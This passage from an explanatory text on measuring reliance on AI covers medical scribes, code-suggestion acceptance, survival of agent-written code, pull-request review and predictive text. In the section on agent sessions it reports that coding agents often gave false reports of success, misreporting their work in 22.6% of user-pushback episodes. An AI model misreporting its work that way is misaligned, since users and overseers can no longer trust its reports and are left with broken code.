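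Researchers should check disputed passages against the audio, because the transcript may contain recognition errors, but this is often impossible. According to O'Kane and colleagues, products differ in how long they keep recordings, and automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence for checking the note. A hospital could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings for a limited time.

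The audio also misses anything nobody says, as when a patient points to a knee or a clinician examines an abdomen in silence. Some clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed now speak their findings aloud so the scribe can include them, for example by telling a patient, "It looks like there's a rash on your right arm." The recording then shows that the clinician reported a rash, but not whether they identified it correctly.

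Even a complete recording of a visit does not determine what counts as an error in the note. Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, with the same notes and transcripts. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if rejecting it was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. About 28% of the sampled notes had at least one confirmed error under the strict standard of the full panel of AI reviewers, compared with 97% under the lenient one. A study of reliance would therefore have to publish its standard along with its error count.

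Researchers also can't avoid the problem by using a clinician's own note as the answer key. In their study of AI reviewers, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. In the one collection they break down by type, missing facts were the most common discrepancy. Clinicians may have reasonably left out some of those facts, since a useful note is shorter than the conversation.

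A recording of a visit does not capture the clinician's unspoken reasoning. A clinician may suspect a serious disease but not name it to the patient before the test results arrive. If the clinician then adds the suspected disease to the note, a researcher with only the recording might classify the addition as unsupported. The scribe's draft omitted the disease because nobody mentioned it during the visit, so the omission is not a failure to summarise the conversation. To classify such an edit correctly, a researcher would have to ask the clinician about it soon after the visit and check the answer against the test results and the rest of the patient's record.

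## Accepting and repairing code suggestions

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, which clinicians cannot do with a visit note. Software that suggests code can also log what happens to every suggestion. Reliance therefore looks easy to measure in programming. Early studies used the simplest measure from those logs, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, first as a sign of the tool's value and later as a sign of trust.

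### What an inline assistant logs

An inline assistant suggests code inside the editor where the programmer is typing. In early versions of GitHub Copilot, the suggestion appeared in grey after the cursor. The programmer pressed a key to accept it or typed something else to reject it.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, all at GitHub, studied 2,047 people who had tried Copilot before its commercial release. Over four weeks, the software counted the suggestions each person saw and accepted, then checked the accepted code at intervals of up to ten minutes. It classed a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was below 33%.

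| What the software counted | Average per user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
| Mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 | 76% of those accepted |
| Completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 48% of those accepted |

The acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown, was 27%. Within ten minutes, users had edited or deleted about half of the suggestions they accepted, so only 13% of those shown remained in the code unchanged.

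The same people rated statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate had the highest correlation with their combined ratings, at 0.24, which leaves about 94% of the variation unexplained. The share of accepted suggestions that stayed unchanged for ten minutes had no correlation with the ratings. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a flawed suggestion can be a useful template, worth more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. People who already liked Copilot may also have accepted more suggestions and given it higher ratings.

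Ziegler and colleagues recommended using acceptance rate for rough monitoring, such as comparing small changes to the same tool, but warned against making it a target. Suppose programmers accept 27 of 100 suggestions. If the software cuts each suggestion in half and shows the second half only to those who accept the first, the same code could count as 54 acceptances out of 127, raising the rate from 27% to 43% without giving programmers any more help.

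### Accepting first and examining later

A log of clicks also doesn't record the work that follows a click. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to complete a short task with Copilot, then watch a recording of their screen and label what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%.

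The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which make it easier to read. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and could not judge the first line until they had seen the rest. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. When Mozannar and colleagues included checking done after acceptance, the average checking time for suggestions accepted unchecked rose from about 3 seconds to 15.

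A log records both kinds of acceptance identically. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recommended counting the suggestions that are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes. This excludes code that a programmer accepts only to read and then deletes, but it still counts code with an unnoticed fault as a success. Studies of how much AI-written code remains months later have the same problem.

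These studies describe an early form of AI programming, in which the software completed a line or a function and a person decided within seconds whether to accept it. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024, more than half of them about Copilot. Many programmers now ask a chatbot for code or give an agent a whole task, and a single acceptance may cover hundreds of lines.

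### Why acceptance is not trust

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Rexin and colleagues (2025) list acceptance rate, questionnaires and interviews as three common ways to study programmers' trust. They chose not to use acceptance rate because it measures behaviour rather than attitude. It is also hard to calculate when programmers get code from a chat window, where they may copy part of an answer or retype it.

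In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue against equating trust with acceptance, partly because people accept code for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they think the AI is, including time pressure, the type of task and the consequences of a mistake.

Their other reason is that even if acceptance did measure trust, a high rate would not show that the trust was appropriate, because the accepted code might be insecure or hard to maintain. Baltes and colleagues note that employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption co-wrote some of the work that equates acceptance with trust.

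Accepting a suggestion does not always mean relying on it either. A programmer who accepts a suggestion to read it with syntax highlighting, then deletes it, has not relied on it, just as a clinician who opens a drafted reply and discards it has not relied on the draft.

### When flawed code is worth accepting

Accept-and-repair means taking an imperfect output on purpose because fixing it is cheaper than starting afresh. If the programmer finds every fault, the rule is simple. Accept the suggestion if

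reading time + expected repair time < time to write the code from scratch

Suppose a library wants a function that calculates fines for late books and skips the days when the library was closed. A programmer would need 12 minutes to write it. Reading the AI's version takes 3 minutes. Half of such suggestions contain a fault that takes 8 minutes to repair, so repairs average 0.5 × 8 = 4 minutes per suggestion. Accepting the AI's version therefore takes 7 minutes on average, 5 fewer than writing the function by hand.

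The programmer may see at once that the suggestion charges for closed days. Reading and repairing it then takes 3 + 8 = 11 minutes, which is still less than 12. Accepting code that one knows to be wrong can therefore be sensible.

The calculation changes if some faults escape notice. As in the rule for proportionate checking, let *p* be the probability of a fault, *d* the probability that the check catches it, and *L* the loss if it gets through. Let *r* be the reading time, *f* the repair time, *w* the writing time, and *q* the probability that the programmer's own code would contain an unnoticed fault. Accept if

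*r* + *p* × *d* × *f* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *w* + *q* × *L*

Suppose reading catches 80% of faults, the programmer's own code has an unnoticed fault 2% of the time, and a missed fault takes 120 minutes of refunds and corrections to resolve. Accepting now takes 3 + 3.2 + 12 = 18.2 minutes on average, while writing from scratch takes 12 + 2.4 = 14.4, so writing the function by hand is the better choice. With these figures, accepting is faster only if a missed fault takes less than 72.5 minutes to resolve.

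The programmer could also accept the suggestion and spend 4 minutes on a test that raises the share of faults caught from 80% to 96%.

| Cost of a missed fault | Accept and repair | Accept, repair and test | Write from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8.2 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| 120 minutes | 18.2 | 13.2 | 14.4 |

The quick reading is enough for a script that one person will use once, but the programmer should accept the same suggestion for the library's fines only with the extra test.

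Accepting flawed code is appropriate, then, if the programmer can expect the effort of finding and fixing its faults, plus the harm from any that remain, to be less than the effort of writing the code. Programmers overrely if they keep a fault that a worthwhile check would have caught. They also overrely if they accept code that they can expect to take longer to read and repair than to write, even if the finished code is perfect. Rejecting the library function because of its one visible fault would be underreliance.

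The right choice can change during a repair. Suppose the programmer has spent 10 minutes trying to fix the function, expects to need another 15, and could write it from scratch in 12. Starting over is now better, because the 10 minutes are gone either way. The original decision to accept the suggestion may still have been reasonable.

The loss must include harm to other people. If the fines are wrong, the library's readers pay them and its staff handle the complaints. A programmer who counts only their own time will accept suggestions too often. The rule also leaves out things that matter to programmers, such as how tiring the work is and what they learn from writing code themselves. It depends on estimates that programmers may get wrong, especially how often the AI makes mistakes and how many of those mistakes they catch.

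### Highlighting the code to repair

Highlights could reduce the effort of accepting and repairing a suggestion by showing programmers where to look, but choosing what to highlight is difficult. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens and assigns each a probability. An improbable token may be a mistake, but it may also be a variable name for which there were many good options, and a probable token may still be wrong.

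Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared highlighting improbable tokens with highlighting tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To find the latter, they had six people correct each AI-written solution and marked every token that at least four of them had changed. Thirty other programmers then each completed three tasks, one without highlights and one with each kind, with a ten-minute limit on each task.

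| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were faster when the highlights marked likely edits than when they marked improbable tokens. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed, because 70% of participants in each of the other two conditions ran out of time, compared with 44% of those who saw likely edits highlighted.

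The highlights also changed what people edited. Of the tokens likely to be edited, 53.5% survived without highlighting and 35.3% with it. For improbable tokens, highlighting made almost no difference (76.8% against 73.9%). About the same share of the AI's code survived overall in all three conditions, so the total survival rate does not show the main effect, a change in where people made their edits.

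These likely edits came from people who had already repaired the same code, and a programmer working on a new problem has no such repairs to draw on. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' edits, but they did not test one. Such a model would also learn from edits that programmers made only for style, so it might highlight correct code, just as the highlights for translators often marked text that was already correct.

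### Whether programmers save the time they expect

The cost rule assumes that programmers can estimate how long each option will take. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks from large, mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

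The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when AI was allowed. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the tasks they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The developers accepted less than 44% of the AI's code in Cursor, a rate that suggests caution, and 75% said they read every line. All of them reported having to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

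The low acceptance rate may help explain the lost time. Programmers accept 44% of suggestions, so they reject about 1.3 for each one they accept. If reading each rejected suggestion also took 3 minutes in the library example, rejected suggestions would use up 3.8 of the 5 minutes saved by each accepted one. A programmer could judge every suggestion correctly and still lose time by asking for too many.

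The developers' skill also mattered. Experts who know a project well can write the code quickly, so AI has less time to save them, and the AI often lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of how the project worked. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of task. One developer using an unfamiliar feature estimated that AI had saved three hours.

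The trial suggests that these developers, at least on average, overrelied on AI when judged by the time they spent. They were free to work without it but kept using it while it slowed them down. There is less evidence that they kept bad code, since their submitted work was of similar quality with and without AI. Some found working with AI less tiring, which could justify a slower method, but they were still wrong about the speed. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

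The tools have since improved. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial that had started the previous August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

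METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and lower pay probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

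People who refuse to work without AI rely on it heavily, but whether that reliance is appropriate depends on gains that the trial could no longer measure. Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but depend on people's own estimates, which may again be mistaken. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

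### What tests can establish

Programmers can reduce the risk of a missed fault by running the code, and this is the check that scientists mention most. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described one recent task they had used AI for. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, but automated tests in only 3% and review by another person in 2%. The shares for tests and review may be too low, because people do not always mention every check and the study counted phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code.

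Code that runs without an error message can still give a wrong answer. This is a particular problem in science, where people often write code to find out something they don't already know. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their own ability to do the task. A study therefore cannot use confidence in place of a record of what people checked.

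A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. For the library, one test might use a book returned five days late, with one closed day in between, and expect a fine for four days. If the function passes, it handles that case correctly, provided the expected answer is right. If the programmer misunderstood the library's rules, the code and the test may contain the same mistake. The test also does not cover books returned early, for which a faulty function might calculate a negative fine.

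Even tests written by a project's own developers miss faults. The SWE-bench benchmark uses such tests to score AI systems' fixes for real problems in open-source software. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11.0% of the fixes that passed were wrong. The researchers confirmed 22 wrong fixes by hand, and 11 of these also passed every other test the developers had written.

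A test can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that the benchmark's tests were often too specific and could fail correct solutions. A test that expects the fine as "£2.00" would fail a function that returns "2.00", even if the library never specified a format.

Some requirements are hard to test, such as whether other people can understand and maintain the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A rejected fix is not necessarily wrong, because maintainers also apply their project's own standards.

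Tests therefore provide ground truth for only part of a program's behaviour. For that part, researchers can calculate the same ratios as for the statements in a grant application. Suppose an AI suggestion fails 6 of 20 tests. If the programmer's final version still fails 2 of those 6, overreliance is 33%. If it also fails 1 of the 14 tests that the suggestion passed, the programmer has broken 7% of the tested behaviour that was correct.

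Researchers should keep some of the tests hidden, because programmers repair whatever the visible tests flag. One of Vasconcelos and colleagues' tasks was to convert numbers to base 7, and the AI's code put an extra zero in every answer. With the zero deleted, the code passed every test that participants could run but still failed in one unusual case. Eight of the 30 participants submitted this version. All eight would have had an overreliance of 0% if they had been scored only on the visible tests.

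## How much code from AI agents is kept

An AI coding agent takes an instruction such as "add online booking for the library's meeting rooms", edits several files, runs commands and tests, and reports back when finished. The programmer rarely clicks to accept individual suggestions, so there is little data for an acceptance rate. Researchers instead check whether the agent's lines are in the next commit (a saved set of changes to a project) and whether they are still in the project months later.

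### From the agent to the commit

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that records their instructions and the agent's actions and links each session to its commits. The researchers replayed every edit the agent made, labelled the lines it added, and looked for those lines in the commit. They report two measures:

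coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left after its own rewrites

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines for the booking page, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. The programmer deletes 28 of those and commits the other 72. Coding efficiency is 72/120 = 60%, and the survival rate is 72/100 = 72%.

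| Who wrote the committed code | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, almost entirely | 65.0% | 69.9% |
| The agent and a human together | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Both kinds of session combined | 59.4% | 65.4% |

Coding efficiency includes many user rejections that the survival rate leaves out. The survival rate seems closer to reliance because it excludes code that the agent itself replaced, but agents typically rewrite their code because the user has objected to it.

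Both measures probably overstate how much agent code people use, because a session never enters the dataset if the user abandons everything the agent wrote. The measures also understate use slightly when a programmer deletes the agent's lines and writes the same idea elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form. The figures in the table come from the 48% of sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits.

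Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, fell from 85% to 69%. The newer users may have had easier tasks or lower standards.

### Better code or less scrutiny

Users kept the largest share of the agent's code when the agent wrote nearly everything, a practice known as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues warn that this may be because the output fitted the request better or because users examined it less, and the share kept doesn't show which.

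The security data give some support to the second explanation. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The agent and a human together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 | 0.08 |

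Vibe-coded commits added warnings at nearly four times the rate of human-written ones. Users who read the code closely might have caught some of these problems. But people may also vibe-code different kinds of programs, such as websites that accept input from strangers, which have more room for security mistakes. A warning also doesn't prove that the code has a flaw an attacker could use.

In sessions with Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Users who let the agent write almost all the code did this about as often as those who wrote more of it themselves. The share rises to 50.2% if interruptions are included. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

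However, users can push back without reading the code. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. A screenshot would not show whether the same feature exposed customers' addresses.

Many user complaints about coding agents concern false reports of success. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used an LLM to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions, including some from the first release of SWE-chat. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Only 9.3% of episodes ended in a visible resolution, and 91.5% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. Tang and colleagues could not see when users silently deleted or fixed the agent's code. Survival measures capture those deletions, so a study of reliance needs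 records of both pushback and code survival.

### After the code is merged

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the main code or reject. Popescu and colleagues found that, after merging, lines written by humans survive longer than lines written by agents, but Xia and Miller found that the two disappear at similar rates.

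*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. Agents had made 1,470 of the requests and humans the rest. In November 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed all 854,139 lines to see how much the results depended on the method. It compared human code with code from two groups of agents available in mid-2025. One group was Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. The other was Devin, which takes on whole tasks.

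Their main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given time. If 10 of every 10,000 untouched human lines are modified on a certain day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 of every 10,000 untouched agent lines are modified that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means that 15 are. A ratio below 1 means that agent code lasts longer.

Rahman and colleagues identified nine choices that any such study has to make:

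| Choice | Effect in these data |
|---|---|
| Follow a line by its content or by its line number | Line numbers recorded about twice as many changes, and only 36% of them were real in a hand check |
| Keep or remove third-party and automatically generated files | The share of human lines modified was 46.5% with these files and 25.0% without |
| Count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests | Devin's ratio was 0.90 by line, 1.56 by block and 1.19 by pull request |
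| Count every edit or only changes to the code's structure | The supervised agents' ratio within projects was 0.81 with every edit and 0.72 with structural changes |
| Infer the reason for a change from keywords or with an LLM | Only keywords suggested that people modify Devin's code for different reasons than human code |
| Compare code across all projects or within each project | Devin's ratio was 0.90 across projects and 1.06 within them |
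| Treat lines from one project as independent or as related | Devin's code lasted a shorter time in 15 of 22 analyses or in 3 |
| Follow the code for a shorter or longer time | Devin's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70 when only requests with eight months of follow-up counted |
| Identify who changed the code by author alone or also by named co-authors | Humans made 87.7% or 83.7% of the later changes to agent code |

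Each option is defensible except perhaps following line numbers, which often mistakes a moved line for a modified one.

### The verdict on Devin

Rahman and colleagues combined the choices about tracking, files, units, edits and comparisons into 88 analyses, which they call specifications. Each group of agents had 22 analyses across projects and 22 within projects. An analysis counted as showing a difference only if the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio excluded 1. The table gives the number of analyses in which agent code was modified sooner than human code, showed no difference, or was modified later.

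| Agents and comparison | Lines treated as independent (sooner / no difference / later) | Lines grouped by project (sooner / no difference / later) |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | 15 / 2 / 5 | 3 / 18 / 1 |
| Devin, within projects | 7 / 4 / 11 | 0 / 22 / 0 |
| Supervised agents, across projects | 1 / 0 / 21 | 0 / 9 / 13 |
| Supervised agents, within projects | 1 / 0 / 21 | 1 / 10 / 11 |

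The results for Devin changed so much because programmers often modify many lines at once. In one project, a single commit that tidied the code's style was the first change to 128 of Devin's lines. Treating those lines as independent counts one decision 128 times, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. In the main comparison by line across projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. Its confidence interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent, but 0.43 to 1.89 when they were grouped by project.

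The three remaining "sooner" results could easily be due to chance. When Rahman and colleagues randomly swapped the labels on pull requests, 35% of the shuffled datasets produced at least as many. This does not establish that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both, and the comparison within projects could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

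The results for the supervised agents are more robust. When lines were grouped by project, these agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and a shorter time in only one. Most of this result comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to be modified at any given time than human lines in the same projects.

### Counting by line and by pull request

A few very large pull requests can reverse a comparison. Suppose an agent and a group of human programmers each contribute five pull requests to a project:

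| Pull requests | Lines in each | Lines later modified in each | Share modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: one large request | 9,600 | 480 | 5% |
| Agent: four small requests | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Humans: five requests | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Programmers later modify 7.2% of the agent's lines (720 of 10,000) and 30% of the humans' lines (300 of 1,000), so the agent's code seems to last much longer. But when the share modified is calculated for each pull request and then averaged, it is 49% for the agent and 30% for the humans, which makes the agent's code seem shorter-lived.

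Similarly, one pull request contains 41.7% of all of Devin's lines, and programmers modified only 4.8% of those lines during the study. Without that request, Devin's hazard ratio by line rises from 0.90 to 1.42, although neither figure differs clearly from 1.

Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting both the number of lines and the number of pull requests, because the two counts serve different purposes. A maintainer who wants to know how much of the code will need changing needs the line count. For a study of reliance, pull requests are usually the better unit, because a reviewer decides whether to merge each request as a whole. Even a request with 9,600 lines requires only one decision, though the stakes may be higher.

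### What survival can show about reliance

Suppose the library's agent writes two functions. One calculates fines correctly, and a programmer deletes it six months later because the library has abolished fines. The other is supposed to export old records but scrambles the dates, and it stays in the code for years because nobody runs it. A survival study would count the correct function as lost and the faulty one as a success.

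Code is often lost for reasons other than defects. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues treat a modification as neutral because programmers also change code to add features or adapt it to new conditions. Their later classification of 5,303 commits supports this. After correcting for the LLMs' classification errors, they estimated that about one in four commits that modified earlier code fixed a defect. The share was almost the same for code from supervised agents (24.0%), Devin (24.4%) and humans (23.6%).

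Survival before the commit is more informative about reliance than survival long after the merge, because a user who deletes the agent's code within a session has probably rejected it. Someone who changes a line months after the merge may never have seen the original request, and the project's needs may have changed. Survival at that point is better evidence of how much maintenance the code needs than of whether the reviewer was right to merge it.

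Researchers could learn more by checking samples of both kept and deleted code. Programmers could test each sample without knowing who wrote it, and the project could record whether the code had ever run. The results would give rates of overreliance and underreliance. The researchers would have to judge deleted code by the project's needs at the time. Otherwise, deleting code because the fines had been abolished would count against the programmer.

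### How reviewers decide whether to merge

A pull request lets people accept or reject an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 28.9% of those from agents and 34.5% of those from humans had no recorded review, so the missing reviews do not mean that reviewers neglect agents in particular.

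In those shared projects, at least one human reviewed about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the humans'. But about 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% on humans' requests. A maintainer who merges a request without comment can leave the same record whether they read every line or none.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries to find out how reviewers think they decide on pull requests. Each practitioner answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

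| Reviewer's answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They approve despite a remaining doubt and make a note of it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| They block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Tests written by the same agent may share the code's mistakes. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written requests are harder to approve, 40.5% said that agents miss the project's context and 29.1% that the code can look right but be wrong. Many also missed having an author who could explain the change.

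Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when they had passed all automated checks. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. The real gap could be smaller, because the question about AI always came second, which may have encouraged people to answer differently.

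Experiments give mixed evidence of such caution. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite two studies of students. In one, by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, though the machine was an older repair tool and not an LLM. In the other, a laboratory study, 28 students did more of some kinds of checking when they knew that an LLM had written the code. In a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human-written or AI-written. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. The experimenters randomly varied the author's job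 title and whether the author had reportedly used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but disclosing AI use did not.

The surveys and the last two experiments may both be right. A label on a short piece of code changes only what the reviewer believes about its origin. A real pull request from an agent may also be larger and submitted by someone who cannot explain it. But the experiments are a reason not to treat reported caution as evidence of careful checking. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that overreliance in code review may depend more on how hard the code is to follow than on who wrote it.

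### Why pull requests from agents fail

Maintainers reject pull requests from some agents much more often than from others. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 85.8% of closed pull requests from Codex, 55.5% from Devin and 55.0% from Copilot, compared with 82.6% from humans. Developers using Codex look at its code before they open a pull request, so they can discard bad code without leaving a public rejection. This may explain part of the gap.

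Nakashima and colleagues read the discussions of 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from humans. In 67.9%, nobody had given a reason. The results for the agents' requests included:

| Reason for closing an agent's request | Share |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 69.0% |
| Someone had solved the problem another way | 9.2% |
| The request had become inactive | 7.5% |
| The author was only trying out an agent | 2.9% |
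| The changes were in the wrong branch or project | 1.8% |
| The request was too large to review | 1.5% |
| It introduced bugs or broke compatibility | 1.1% |

Bugs or broken compatibility were the stated reason for rejecting only six of the 545 agent requests. Inactivity accounted for 32.1% of Devin's rejections, partly because Devin automatically closes requests that nobody has responded to. Rejections for inactivity don't indicate the quality of the code, and neither do closures of experiments that nobody meant to merge.

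Faults in the code may still explain more rejections than reviewers say. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analysed 8,106 pull requests in which agents tried to fix problems, and found that the unmerged ones often had failing tests or incomplete fixes. A maintainer who sees a failed test may close the request without commenting.

A merge is also weak evidence that the code does what the agent said it would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software faster. Only one in nine included a performance test, and those that did were not detectably more likely to be merged. Most of the tests in merged fixes also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them could not show that the fix had worked.

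## How AI suggestions and drafts shape what people write

A test can show whether code works, whoever thought of it, but there is no such test for a letter or an opinion essay, whose value lies partly in saying what the writer thinks. Suppose Farah wants to write to her council about a plan to close a shopping street to cars. An AI drafts a 200-word letter in favour, and she changes ten words and sends it. A log of her edits shows that she changed 5% of the draft. If she would have written much the same letter alone, the AI only saved her some typing. If she would have written about her father, who can't walk far from a car park, the AI changed what the council hears from her. The log is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the letter she would have written alone.

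Logs can also fail to show the AI's influence on words that people type themselves. Farah might reject a suggested sentence about cleaner air and then write her own sentence on the subject. The log would record that sentence as hers, although the topic came from the AI.

Researchers can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning some people to write without AI. This shows the average effect of AI, but not the letter Farah would have written without it. If researchers ask each person to write a draft without AI first, as in the judge-advisor experiment, they can compare that person's writing before and after AI help, though committing to a draft may make people harder to influence. They can also slant the suggestions towards one side for some participants and towards the opposite side for others. If the texts differ in the same direction as the slants, general effects of using AI,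 such as faster writing, can't explain the difference.

### Writing with and without suggestions

The simplest writing assistant is predictive text, the row of likely next words above a phone keyboard. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each. The keyboard showed suggestions for some captions, hid them for others, and showed them only when the model was confident for the rest. The model was small, predated the chatbot era, and had no access to the photographs.

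Arnold and colleagues counted a word as predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter, even when the keyboard was hiding the suggestions. They could therefore compare all the captions on the same measure:

| Suggestions | Predictable words per caption | Unpredictable words per caption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |
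| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when they had suggestions. Arnold and colleagues suggest two reasons. A writer about to type "hitter" may see "man" and take it instead, and one about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" and skip "green". Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, since people wrote their longest captions when they had to type every letter. The instructions asked for specific captions, so leaving out "green" made a caption worse, but participants strongly preferred having suggestions. An edit log would not record the omission because the writer never typed the word.

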